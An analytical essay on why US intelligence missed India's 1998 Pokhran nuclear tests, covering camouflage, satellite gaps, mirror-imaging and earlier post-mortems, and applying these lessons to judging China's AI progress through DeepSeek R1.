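# The CIA's failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests, and what it teaches about judging rivals' AI progress

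## How India prepared its 1998 tests without being noticed

On the afternoon of 11 May 1998, India exploded three nuclear devices under the Thar Desert, at a military range near Pokhran in the north-western state of Rajasthan. Two smaller explosions followed on 13 May. India had tested only once before, in 1974, and the United States had tried for years to keep it from testing again. US intelligence gave no warning. The case is relevant today because the United States now has to judge how advanced China's artificial intelligence is and how China intends to use it.

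Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), by Strobe Talbott, then the deputy secretary of state, describes how senior US officials learned of the tests that Monday morning. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard from her deputy, who had heard from CNN. When Talbott called General John Gordon, the second-ranking official at the CIA, for details, Gordon knew nothing about the tests. The secretary of state and the national security adviser, who were together at the White House, had also just heard from CNN. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had announced the tests himself. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) reported that US agencies learned of the blasts from seismic monitoring. Some technical office may well have done so, but if so, the news was slow to reach senior officials. *A Major Intelligence Failure*, by John Pike, noted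 that the national security adviser still had no independent confirmation that afternoon.

Three weeks after the tests, George Tenet said, "We did not get it right. Period" (quoted in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a briefing for Congress by Best, 1998). As Director of Central Intelligence, Tenet ran the CIA and led the US intelligence agencies as a group, known as the Intelligence Community. The agencies had failed to give warning, meaning a judgement that reaches decision-makers before an event, in time for them to act. Warning depends on collection (gathering raw information by satellite, intercepted communications, human sources or public material) and analysis (deciding what the information means).

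Analysts also have to distinguish what a state is technically able to do (its capability) from what it has decided or is likely to decide to do (its intention). They were broadly right about India's capability. In 1997 the CIA had told Congress that India could assemble a few nuclear weapons at short notice. But specialists at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, thought poorly of Indian designs and reasoned that Indian scientists, knowing this, would not want to risk a failed test. In fact, the Indian scientists wanted to test because the 1974 device had been inadequate.

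### From the 1974 test to the 1995 protest

India's 1974 test, also at Pokhran, had surprised Washington too and led to an official review of what had gone wrong. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and did not order a second. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) traces how often India came close to testing again in the following years. Gandhi agreed to another test in 1982 or 1983 but changed her mind within 24 hours, apparently without any American finding out.

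The United States did detect test preparations in late 1995, when its satellites photographed work at Pokhran under Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. Burr (2013) has published some of the declassified messages in which officials discussed the pictures. The officials tracked the cables that would carry measurements from a device in its shaft, the mound of earth that would plug the shaft, and the number of trucks and people at the site. The pictures were hard to interpret. The cables seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, perhaps only because the camera angle had changed, and one official called the evidence "clear as mud".

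The State Department decided in December to protest anyway. Ambassador Frank Wisner met Rao's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. The *New York Times* published the story on 15 December. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who said India would act responsibly, and no test took place.

Admiral David Jeremiah, the retired officer whom Tenet asked to review the 1998 failure, believed that US pressure had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996, but this is hard to prove. Rao later told the Indian editor Shekhar Gupta that the decision had been his own. In ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary*, Gupta speculates, on circumstantial evidence alone, that Rao never meant to test and staged the preparations to buy his scientists time.

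When Wisner showed Indian officials the photograph in protest, he also revealed what the satellites could pick out and which objects on the ground had given the work away. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that this gave India an excellent understanding of the signs US imagery analysts looked for. Jeremiah thought the ambassador's disclosure and the press reports had hurt only "a little bit". He defended using the intelligence this way, arguing that intelligence has no value if it stays inside a building, but he thought the agencies should have worked on finding new indicators after giving some away.

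Events in 1996 had already suggested that US intelligence was missing some of India's test preparations. Vajpayee first became prime minister that May, for less than two weeks. He authorised tests, and engineers placed at least one device in a shaft before he called the operation off because he was unsure his government would survive. US intelligence reportedly noticed increased activity at Pokhran that spring, but according to Fair it missed the device. In August, out of office, Vajpayee asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy told Washington that he and his party would favour a test.

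### The spring of 1998

That party was the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to be an open nuclear power. Its manifesto for the elections of early 1998 promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", meaning to bring them openly into India's forces. Karl Inderfurth, then the senior State Department official for South Asia, pointed out in an oral history published by ADST that the party never explicitly wrote that it would test. But he thought that, given the manifesto and the party's history, a test should not have been a surprise.

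After the election, the BJP's leaders softened their public statements on nuclear weapons. Vajpayee said on 18 March that the nuclear option remained open but that there was "no time-frame" for using it. Howard Diamond's *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* (1998) quotes a State Department official who thought there might be "nothing new" in Indian policy.

Vajpayee moved fast in private. He took office on 19 March and met his senior nuclear and missile scientists the next day. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Shakti* (2001), a detailed secondary account that draws on the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa, reports that Vajpayee told them at that meeting to be ready. On 28 March he won a confidence vote, which he had not done in 1996. Pakistan tested a new medium-range missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April, and Fair dates the Indian decision to test to 8 April.

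On 13 April, five days after that decision, the CIA's South Asia analysts issued a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. According to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, they barely discussed the nuclear issue, and where they did, they suggested that a decision to change India's nuclear weapons policy was not imminent. Richelson thinks India's retreat in 1995 may have helped persuade US analysts that this government would hold back too.

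The day after the paper appeared, a US delegation under Bill Richardson, the ambassador to the United Nations, arrived in New Delhi to urge restraint. Vajpayee told Richardson there was no need to worry, since India would first carry out a strategic review and set up a national security council. Lal Krishna Advani, the home minister, assured him that the BJP knew the difference between campaign rhetoric and the demands of governing. John Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reported for the Associated Press that a State Department spokesman later counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials had denied any immediate plan to test. The spokesman accused India of "a campaign of duplicity". Inderfurth, who had travelled with Richardson, said more carefully that the Americans had received what they "took to be" assurances.

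Some of the Indians who gave assurances may have believed them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former ambassador to India, argued on ABC (1998) that the people promising a strategic review did not know that the decision to test had already been made, and Jeremiah found some evidence that part of the Indian leadership did not know. Pakistan's prime minister wrote to Clinton at the start of April to warn him about India's nuclear plans. Asked about such Pakistani warnings, Jeremiah said they had been coming "since about 1974, I think".

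### Concealment at the site

Intelligence officers distinguish denial, which hides real activity from an observer, from deception, which gives the observer a false picture. India did both, but the evidence for denial is much stronger.

Very few people knew of the plan, and according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive they did not include India's president or defence minister. The date was also chosen partly to protect secrecy. The scientists needed 30 days from the order. The president was due to tour Latin America from 26 April to 10 May, and a test would have embarrassed him abroad. The daughter of Rajagopala Chidambaram, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, was to marry on 27 April, and his absence would have made people wonder. The tests were therefore set for 11 May. The army collected the devices from their vaults in Mumbai at about three in the morning on 1 May, flew them to Rajasthan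 and drove them to the test range.

At Pokhran, an army engineer regiment did much of the work at night. Before dawn the men returned heavy equipment to the same parking spots, so that an analyst comparing two photographs would conclude it had never moved. They shaped heaps of dug sand to look like the wind-blown dunes around them, buried the cables, and put the native plants back on top. Clark adds that scientists travelled in small groups under false identities and wore army fatigues on the range, so that they would look like maintenance crews from above.

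Two circumstances helped hide the preparations without any deception by India. First, India had built its bomb without copying American, Russian, Chinese or French practice. Jeremiah said that US agencies were applying the criteria they would expect of familiar systems and "not necessarily the way they [the Indians] went about doing it". Second, the site had been busy for years, so preparing a real test added relatively little movement. A US official told CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* that recent activity had looked routine.

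### Gaps in the satellites' schedule

Indian scientists also knew when to stop work. Anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass over a given place, and amateurs with binoculars had tracked American spy satellites for decades. A week after the tests, the independent analyst Allen Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, did the calculation for Pokhran from public orbital data. He counted five satellites, three that photograph in visible light and infrared and two that use radar. In the days before the tests, he found gaps of three to more than seven hours, usually two a day, when none was overhead.

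Thomson's passes can be set beside the Nuclear Weapon Archive's timetable for the last day.

| Time in India | Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May, 8.30 p.m. | Sunday, 11 a.m. | Engineers seal the shaft holding the smallest device |
| 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 12.30 to 4.30 p.m. | Work continues on the largest device; optical satellites pass five times |
| 11 May, 4 a.m. | 6.30 p.m. | Engineers finish sealing the second shaft; a radar satellite passes |
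| 7.30 a.m. | 10 p.m. | Engineers seal the third shaft, in a gap of nearly six hours |
| 9 a.m. | 11.30 p.m. | Planned time of the test; the wind forces a delay |
| About 9.45 a.m. | Monday, just after midnight | An optical satellite passes |
| 3.44 p.m. | 6.14 a.m. | The three devices explode, in a gap of more than four hours |
| About 6.10 p.m. | 8.40 a.m. | The next satellite, a radar one, passes |

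The last device went into the ground unobserved, and the explosion itself fell inside a gap. But the engineers worked on the largest device through an evening with five optical passes, so timing alone cannot have hidden them. They needed the darkness and the camouflage as well. (Thomson could only calculate for satellites whose orbits were publicly known. He wondered whether others were filling the gaps, and concluded that if so, they had not been looking at Pokhran or nobody had been paying attention.)

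Sandstorms are a weaker explanation. Tenet told lawmakers that India had chosen a season of frequent storms to blind the satellites, and Indian newspapers took up the same idea. Thomson said that checking it would require local weather records. The account of how the scientists settled on 11 May includes a presidential tour and a wedding but doesn't mention the weather.

### A watch that was regular but not constant

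The Intelligence Community's scrutiny of Pokhran was "regular, but not constant", according to Best. The trade magazine Geospatial World reports that satellites photographed the site only once every six to 24 hours. By Thomson's count, the five satellites passed over Pokhran at least a dozen times a day. If the magazine is right, nobody had ordered a picture of the site on most of those passes, so the orbits were not the main limit on coverage.

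The reason was that other targets had priority for satellite coverage. Hostile "rogue states" such as Iraq and North Korea got comprehensive coverage. Dangerous programmes in otherwise friendly countries had to compete for what was left, and Jeremiah wanted them to compete on more even terms. Military commanders also had high priority. When a commander has troops on the ground, Jeremiah said, "we throw assets at him", sometimes well beyond what the job requires. He compared the problem to dividing a few aircraft carriers among the Persian Gulf, the Mediterranean and the Pacific, where someone has to decide which region goes without.

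In 1998 it was unclear who set the priorities for collecting intelligence. Tenet had direct authority only over the CIA. The agencies that flew the satellites, interpreted the pictures and intercepted communications belonged to the Defense Department, whose secretary controlled their budgets. A 1996 law gave Tenet's office a stronger say over collection priorities, but the first of the new senior officials meant to help him use it was not confirmed until May 1998, the month of the tests.

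Other kinds of collection did not make up for the thin coverage. Porter Goss, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, complained of a shortage of human sources in India. One administration official told Gertz, "Our overhead saw and heard nothing," apparently referring to intercepted signals as well as photographs.

### The pictures nobody read

The agencies also collected more than they could study. Jeremiah said there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" at the end of each day that nobody had looked at. Best traces this to budgets, because officials find it easier to justify an expensive satellite than the salaries of people to study its pictures. Jeremiah said one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. For his review, he put ten analysts and three support staff on the material for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something might be going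 on, but by then they knew what they were looking for. He warned that similar activity had come and gone throughout the 1990s, and that the hard part in real time was recognising that the last few days were different.

CBS News, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that a satellite picked up clear evidence of test preparations at midnight on Sunday, Washington time, six hours before the blasts. The analysts who followed India's nuclear programme were all off duty because nothing unusual had turned up earlier, and they saw the pictures when they came to work on Monday, after the explosions. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, an imagery analyst did spot suspicious activity and was waiting for someone to review his findings when the news broke. When asked whether a single person had been on duty while the others slept, Jeremiah said he did not know.

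Burr accepts that satellite imagery could have given early warning and that nobody analysed it in time. The public evidence for the pictures taken at midnight Washington time comes mostly from unnamed officials, though Thomson's table does put an optical satellite over Pokhran at that hour. It was then after nine in the morning in India, by which time the scientists had meant to fire. If the wind had been right, the test would have been over before the pictures were taken. The analysts had six hours to study them only because of the weather, and a warning in that time would have let Clinton do little more than telephone Vajpayee, whereas the 1995 protest had followed weeks of watching.

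### The missile-range story

A popular Indian account credits the success to a diversion. In Clark's version, which goes back to an *Indian Express* report of 15 May 1998, India was preparing to fire a small anti-aircraft missile from Chandipur, an east coast test range more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. It moved in extra equipment to make the launch look like a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that the Americans watched closely. US satellites then turned to Chandipur, leaving Pokhran with little or no coverage. EurAsian Times' *How American CIA Failed To Detect India's Vajpayee-Era Nuclear Test Preparations* repeats the story and adds that a Chinese listening post prepared for an Agni launch.

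Jeremiah, who had seen the classified record, said when asked about this that he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report". US officials' statements at the time also count against it. One told Gertz that the agencies had been watching Pokhran "fairly carefully and on a fairly regular basis", and if the midnight pictures exist, a satellite was photographing the site on the morning of the test. India may have made a show of a missile launch, but nobody has shown that this made the Americans miss any pictures of Pokhran.

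A reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was due to American intelligence failure and how much to India's success in keeping the secret. "About equal," he said. On the American side, he cited a shortage of intelligence assets assigned to the problem and competing demands for them elsewhere. His full report remains classified, so outsiders can't check his assessment. The two causes were also connected, because satellites and analysts were sent where officials expected trouble, and that spring the officials who had listened to Vajpayee's government did not expect any from India.

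## Admiral Jeremiah's diagnosis of mirror-imaging, and whether it holds

Tenet gave Admiral Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to find out why the agencies had missed the tests. Jeremiah invited comments from every agency involved. His report is still secret, so the public knows his findings from his press conference on 2 June 1998 and from an unclassified list of recommendations, which Richelson later published. Jeremiah warned the reporters that they would get a distorted picture because he couldn't discuss many of the recommendations.

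Jeremiah's "bottom line" was that both intelligence and policy officials had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". This error is known as mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor weighs costs, benefits and promises the way you would.

### The argument against a test

Jeremiah's remarks suggest that officials in Washington reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Politicians make promises in campaigns and drop them once they are in office and see how hard the job is.
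2. A nuclear test would cost India a great deal economically.
3. India had no reason to test that was strong enough to justify the cost.
4. So the BJP government would not test.

The claim about campaign promises is true of many parties, but it was a poor guide to the BJP, which Jeremiah called "dead serious". The party had lost office after 13 days in 1996 and governed in a 14-party coalition in 1998, so it wanted to act as fast as it could.

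The claim about economic costs was correct. American law provided for sanctions, and a 1994 act had left the president little room to waive them. India also stood to lose the closer relationship that Washington had been offering since 1997, with a series of cabinet-level visits and a planned trip by Clinton.

The argument's main error was the claim that India had no strong reason to test. Fair, who interviewed American officials in early 1999, argues that they missed how much India now stood to lose by waiting. Indian scientists knew that the 1974 device was not good enough for a reliable weapon, but there was no hurry to test as long as India could do so whenever it liked. Then in 1995 governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and India expected a treaty banning all nuclear tests to come into force around September 1999. India's economy was also becoming more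 dependent on foreign trade, so later sanctions would hurt more. On this view, testing in 1998 would harm India, but less than testing in 2000. The scientists had reportedly prepared devices in October 1997 too, but the prime minister at the time, I. K. Gujral, did not let them go ahead.

American officials had mostly thought about what India would lose by testing. A State Department official told Fair that even in 1999 the Americans could not work out "why in the hell they would jeopardize all of this", meaning everything Washington had promised. India valued those promises less than the Americans did.

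Fair thinks India was wrong about the deadline. Clinton wanted the test ban, but influential senators opposed it, and India seems to have given more weight to Clinton's assurances. An American analyst who understood the Senate could have seen that the treaty might never take effect and concluded that India was in no hurry. To predict the test, the analyst would have needed to know what India believed about the treaty, even though that belief was mistaken.

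### How specialists come to mirror-image

Analysts resent the charge of mirror-imaging, and they have some reason to. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher. Davis points out that specialists spend years studying foreign leaders' speeches, biographies and past decisions to understand those leaders on their own terms. This is usually good enough, but where evidence is missing, he argues, analysts fill the gaps with what would make sense to them as "American-trained rationalists".

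His examples include the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilise but reasoned that shrewd rulers do not start wars they know they will lose. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was convinced he would lose power unless he risked a war to reopen talks about the Sinai, which Israel had taken in 1967. As with India, the analysts had a reasonable idea of the risks of acting, but not of what the leader expected to lose by holding back.

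In the spring of 1998, American officials had to guess what Vajpayee's small inner circle wanted. No American agency is publicly known to have had a source within it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a wrong guess about intentions combines with too much trust in satellites. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an Indian test at 20% before looking at satellite pictures. If India is not planning a test, the pictures show nothing unusual 95% of the time. If it is, they miss the preparations 20% of the time. The analyst then looks at the pictures and sees nothing unusual.

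In 1,000 hypothetical springs like this one, India plans a test in 200, and the satellites miss the preparations in 40 of those. India plans no test in the other 800, and the site looks quiet in 760 of those. The site therefore looks quiet in 800 springs altogether (40 + 760), and a test is coming in only 5% of them, so an analyst who sees a quiet site can reasonably relax a little.

Now suppose India has learned to hide its work, so that the satellites miss the preparations 80% of the time. The site looks quiet in 160 of the 200 springs with a test and in the same 760 without one. When the site looks quiet, the chance of a test is therefore 160 out of 920, or about 17%, which is close to the analyst's original estimate. An analyst who doesn't know about the concealment will still say 5%.

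Mirror-imaging affects the original estimate. An analyst who thinks that no sensible government would test might start by putting the chance of a test at 3%, and would end near 2.5% even if they correctly judged how much the satellites miss.

| Estimate before looking | Chance that satellites miss real preparations | Estimate after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% |
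| 3% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.6% |

An analyst who makes both mistakes ends up putting the chance of a test at 0.6%, when the right answer on these numbers is 17%. Learning about India's camouflage would raise that estimate only to 2.5%. A low starting estimate also weakens the effect of a real sighting. If the satellites catch something despite the concealment, an analyst who started at 20% should now put the chance of a test at about 50%, while one who started at 3% should reach only 11%.

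### Other reasons to expect restraint

Officials could have judged a test unlikely from India's record alone, without mirror-imaging. India had considered or prepared tests several times since 1974 and had held back each time. Its denials had been reliable too. In December 1995 the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, flatly denied that India had meant to test, and no test followed. According to Fair, Washington took the denial as a sign that India was backing down, because testing after such a statement would have wrecked the government's credibility.

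Clark advises analysts to respond to such assurances by looking for evidence of the opposite intention. This makes sense for deciding where to point satellites, but anyone who simply believed the opposite of what Mukherjee said would have been wrong.

The record also made activity at Pokhran harder to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the site looks busy in half of all springs without a test and in 80% of springs with one. Signs of work there would then raise the estimated chance of a test from 20% to only 29%. Jeremiah made a similar point when he said that activity had come and gone for years. He also expected CIA analysts to protest that they had considered contrary views, and said they had reached the same answer as they had "over the last decade or so".

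However, that record came mostly from other parties. Vajpayee had ordered tests in his brief first term. American officials may not have known about the order, but he had more or less told their ambassador afterwards what he wanted. They therefore had good reason to treat this government differently from its predecessors.

An outside expert made the same forecast as the government's analysts, as Best points out. Marshall Bouton, an American scholar of India, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the 1998 election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by "going openly nuclear". Bouton argued that the party had to be cautious to hold its coalition together, whereas Jeremiah thought the weak coalition had made the party hurry. Bouton based his forecast on Indian politics, so it's hard to call it mirror-imaging, although he too expected India to avoid a damaging quarrel.

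Jeremiah said that several other nations he had talked to had not expected the tests either. He did not name them, and their officials may have shared American assumptions about what a sensible government would do. But their surprise makes it less likely that the failure was due to something peculiar to the CIA, and more likely that India had left little evidence to find.

US agencies did expect Pakistan to test after India, and it did so in late May. Pakistan also faced sanctions, so the analysts clearly did not believe that the threat of sanctions would stop every government. But they could still have been mirror-imaging. Many Americans would have expected their own country to test if its main rival had just done so, and analysts who judge other governments by their own will forecast correctly when the two happen to be alike.

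Fair's interviews are the most direct evidence of what officials thought, and they are mixed. Several people told her they had thought that India had no incentive to test, or that existing penalties and rewards were holding it back. They had become more confident after the success of 1995. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that "people were more concerned about the missile deployments". But one State Department official called the surprise "tactical, but not strategic", meaning that the date had been unexpected but the decision had not. Someone at the Defense Department recalled that Richard Celeste, the ambassador in New Delhi, had warned that India might test within about a year. All of them were speaking after the tests, when it was easy to remember having been worried.

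Davis warns of the same hindsight bias in post-mortems. Critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done and underrate how unclear the evidence was. Jeremiah accepted that reviews make problems look obvious, and he rejected a reporter's suggestion that there had been "very strong indications" of a test. He said the indications had pointed the other way, because India was saying publicly that it would not test and that it would create a national security council.

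He also blamed the competition for satellites and analysts. This cause is partly separate from mirror-imaging, because the agencies would have been short of both no matter what they believed about India. But expectations influenced how officials divided the satellites and analysts they had. If missiles seemed the more urgent problem, it made sense to spend more effort on them.

The evidence for mirror-imaging is therefore strongest in how officials judged India's incentives. They overestimated how much India valued what Washington was offering and missed its reasons for hurrying. The evidence is weaker in how they judged the BJP's promises, because India's past restraint gave them some reason to expect more restraint. Jeremiah may also have put too much weight on the BJP. Fair thinks a government led by another party might have tested for the same strategic reasons. If so, officials who took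 the BJP's manifesto seriously would have been right in 1998 but could still have missed a test by a government that had made no such promises.

### Jeremiah's recommendations and the 1974 post-mortem

Jeremiah wanted the agencies to bring in outside experts more systematically, especially at turning points such as the BJP's election, and to include people who had lived in the country concerned. He wanted contrarians to draw a different conclusion from the same evidence and test it. He wanted intelligence collection to give a fairer share of attention to dangers in friendly countries. He also wanted the agencies to run their satellites, intercepts and human sources as one system, so that a lead from one could direct the others. He asked for more and better-trained people, with better tools, to read what came in. He wanted a manager below the director with authority over all the agencies,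 and he urged experienced officials to take more risks without waiting for orders.

In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, Tenet (1998) accepted all the recommendations. He told Joan Dempsey, his new deputy for managing the agencies as a group, to draw up a plan for each recommendation. He also asked Americans not to judge their intelligence services by a single event.

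Senator Richard Shelby was harsher. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998), he called the failure "colossal" and quoted Jeremiah as describing the shortcomings as "chronic". He blamed some of them on cuts in money and staff since the Cold War. Shelby also said that the classified report described a pattern of complacency. Jeremiah had objected when a reporter suggested that word, saying, "I don't think that is fair." He also noted that nobody had died, unlike in the bombings of American forces in Beirut and at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia, and he recommended no punishments. The report may be tougher than Jeremiah's public remarks, or Shelby may have read it more severely than Jeremiah intended.

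Many of the recommendations were not new. After India's first test, the director's Intelligence Community Staff had carried out a similar review, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974). The staff blamed the low priority given to India's nuclear programme and poor communication between intelligence collectors and analysts. Analysts had assumed that the "other guy" was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions, and reporting on the subject had fallen off in the 20 months before the test. The agencies had also paid more attention to India's capabilities than its intentions. They had requested satellite photographs but never asked the national photo-interpretation centre to study them.

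The 1974 failure also helps test the diagnosis of mirror-imaging. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes a formal intelligence estimate from August 1972 that put the chance of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". The reviewers criticised the estimate for "waffling" and thought 60-40 in favour would have been better. It was still a reasonable estimate, but the agencies gave no warning because few people followed up on the question. By January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi thought an early test less likely than before, partly because India's economy was in trouble. India tested four months later. Reasoning from economic costs had therefore misled American officials about India once before 1998.

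Richelson calls the official explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar". He lists five recommendations from the first one:

- give more priority to the spread of nuclear weapons;
- make better use of human sources;
- support human intelligence with technical analysis;
- make sure that specialists study the photographs analysts request;
- try new methods of analysis.

By January 1975 officials could name at least nine actions taken in response. But a follow-up review, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976), described a basic disconnect between policymakers and the people who set intelligence priorities, who were still unsure how much policymakers cared about proliferation. According to the archive's summary of that review, the 1974 recommendations had little impact.

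In August 1998 Best noted that two large official reviews in 1996 had also called for better coordination. He thought a new law and new officials might bring some improvement, but he expected mindsets to persist even with outside experts and contrarian analysis. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which investigated the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, counted Jeremiah's review among several earlier ones that had found many of the same obstacles to good analysis.

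Consulting outside experts might also have left the forecast unchanged. Bouton, the kind of person Jeremiah wanted the agencies to consult, expected restraint. Davis argues that deep expertise can make people slower to notice a break with the past, because they have more to unlearn. He quotes a senior CIA analyst who missed the fall of the Berlin Wall and thought his most expert colleagues had taken the longest to see what was happening. Davis still favours contrarian exercises, but says analysts usually keep their original judgement afterwards. Even raising the estimate for India from 3% to 20% would not have amounted to a warning, but it might have persuaded someone to order more pictures of Pokhran and have an analyst read them over the weekend.

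### Whether a warning would have mattered

A reporter asked Jeremiah whether proper intelligence could have prevented the tests. "Personal opinion, no," he said. Although he credited American pressure with stopping earlier tests, he did not think Washington could have dissuaded this Indian government.

Many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed. One experienced diplomat told her that India wanted to test for strategic reasons that the United States could not remove. Even to attempt it, Washington would have had to press China much harder over its help for Pakistan's nuclear programme, and at least start talking about giving up its own nuclear weapons. The diplomat asked whether Americans would rather have had an India with nuclear weapons or an India with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Nobody can verify these judgements, and they are convenient for officials who failed to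 foresee the tests, since that failure is easier to forgive if a warning would have changed nothing. But Vajpayee had decided to test knowing that sanctions would follow, so another threat of sanctions would probably not have stopped him.

A warning could still have helped with Pakistan. Fair found that American officials had no plan for what to do after an Indian test. They had run exercises on how a conflict between India and Pakistan might escalate, but none on a new round of nuclear testing. Three days after India's first tests, Strobe Talbott and General Anthony Zinni, the American commander for the region, left for Islamabad to persuade Pakistan not to respond. An official close to the effort told Fair that they went "empty-handed". They could only remind the Pakistanis of the sanctions a test would bring, and Pakistan was already under some American sanctions. A better offer might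 not have worked, given the pressure on Pakistan to match India. But the United States could have prepared one at any time after 1995, without knowing when India would test.

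## Judging how capable China's AI is

Writers on AI have seldom drawn on India's 1998 tests. The clearest mention is in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026). They define a strategic technological surprise as a technical development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and so requires a major response. The paper lists India's tests among its historical examples, as a surprise caused by a new capability. It lists DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American officials in January 2025, as one caused by unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't use either case to draw conclusions about the other.

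AI researchers who look to nuclear history tend to choose episodes from before India's 1998 tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. It also covers the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

The Indian tests probably do not belong under new capabilities. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so American officials were surprised in 1998 by the decision to test and its timing. The tests did improve India's capability somewhat, because they let its scientists refine the old design. DeepSeek was nearly the reverse case, since everyone knew that Chinese companies wanted to build strong models and the surprise was that one of them could. Langan Riekhof and Lin call their framework provisional, and both cases fit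 their description of unexpected behaviour, in which the surprised party had expected the opposite. But the first Soviet atomic bomb is a closer precedent for misjudging a rival's technical progress.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA's director had given mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test came less than a year before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum when they write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but its dates do not support that figure. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy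 Water Project* puts the error at nearly three years.

US analysts' forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as they worked on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that in October 1946, with very little evidence, they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted there would be one before 1953. Five days before the test, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they repeated that date in September, after the test but three days before Truman announced it.

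The analysts had relied too heavily on the Soviet Union's shortage of uranium. The country lacked high-grade ore, the United States and Britain had taken control of foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Such calcium can be used to extract uranium metal, and the United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets might be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this was far more than their estimate of Soviet ore reserves allowed, but they kept the estimate. The Soviets were in fact mining usable low-grade ore in the Urals.

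The analysts also used the American bomb project as a timetable for the Soviet one. But as Steury points out, the Soviets had spies and German scientists, and they knew for certain that a bomb would work. The Americans didn't have these advantages to the same degree when they started.

### DeepSeek's R1

Many American officials similarly assumed that Chinese companies could not build competitive models at scale without the most advanced AI chips, which US export controls kept out of China.

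DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) rates R1's performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters.

The training cost that people quoted, under $6 million, was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report says this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train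 R1. Together, those runs took roughly 142,000 chip-hours, or $285,000 at the same rent. R1 was therefore cheap to add to V3, but the figures don't show what DeepSeek spent learning how to make either model.

The V3 figures are plausible, though some observers doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compares them with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's size and training data to the computing it needs. For a model like V3, the formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported, so DeepSeek's efficiency is consistent with known scaling laws. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model with similar or worse performance, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about 11 times as many as V3.

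The officials were partly right about chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But the officials wrongly treated the shortage as a limit on what Chinese engineers could achieve. Langan Riekhof and Lin credit DeepSeek with tailoring its software to the chips it had. Engineers had known how to do this for decades but had mostly stopped as better hardware kept getting cheaper. Soviet engineers had similarly found ways to work with poor ore.

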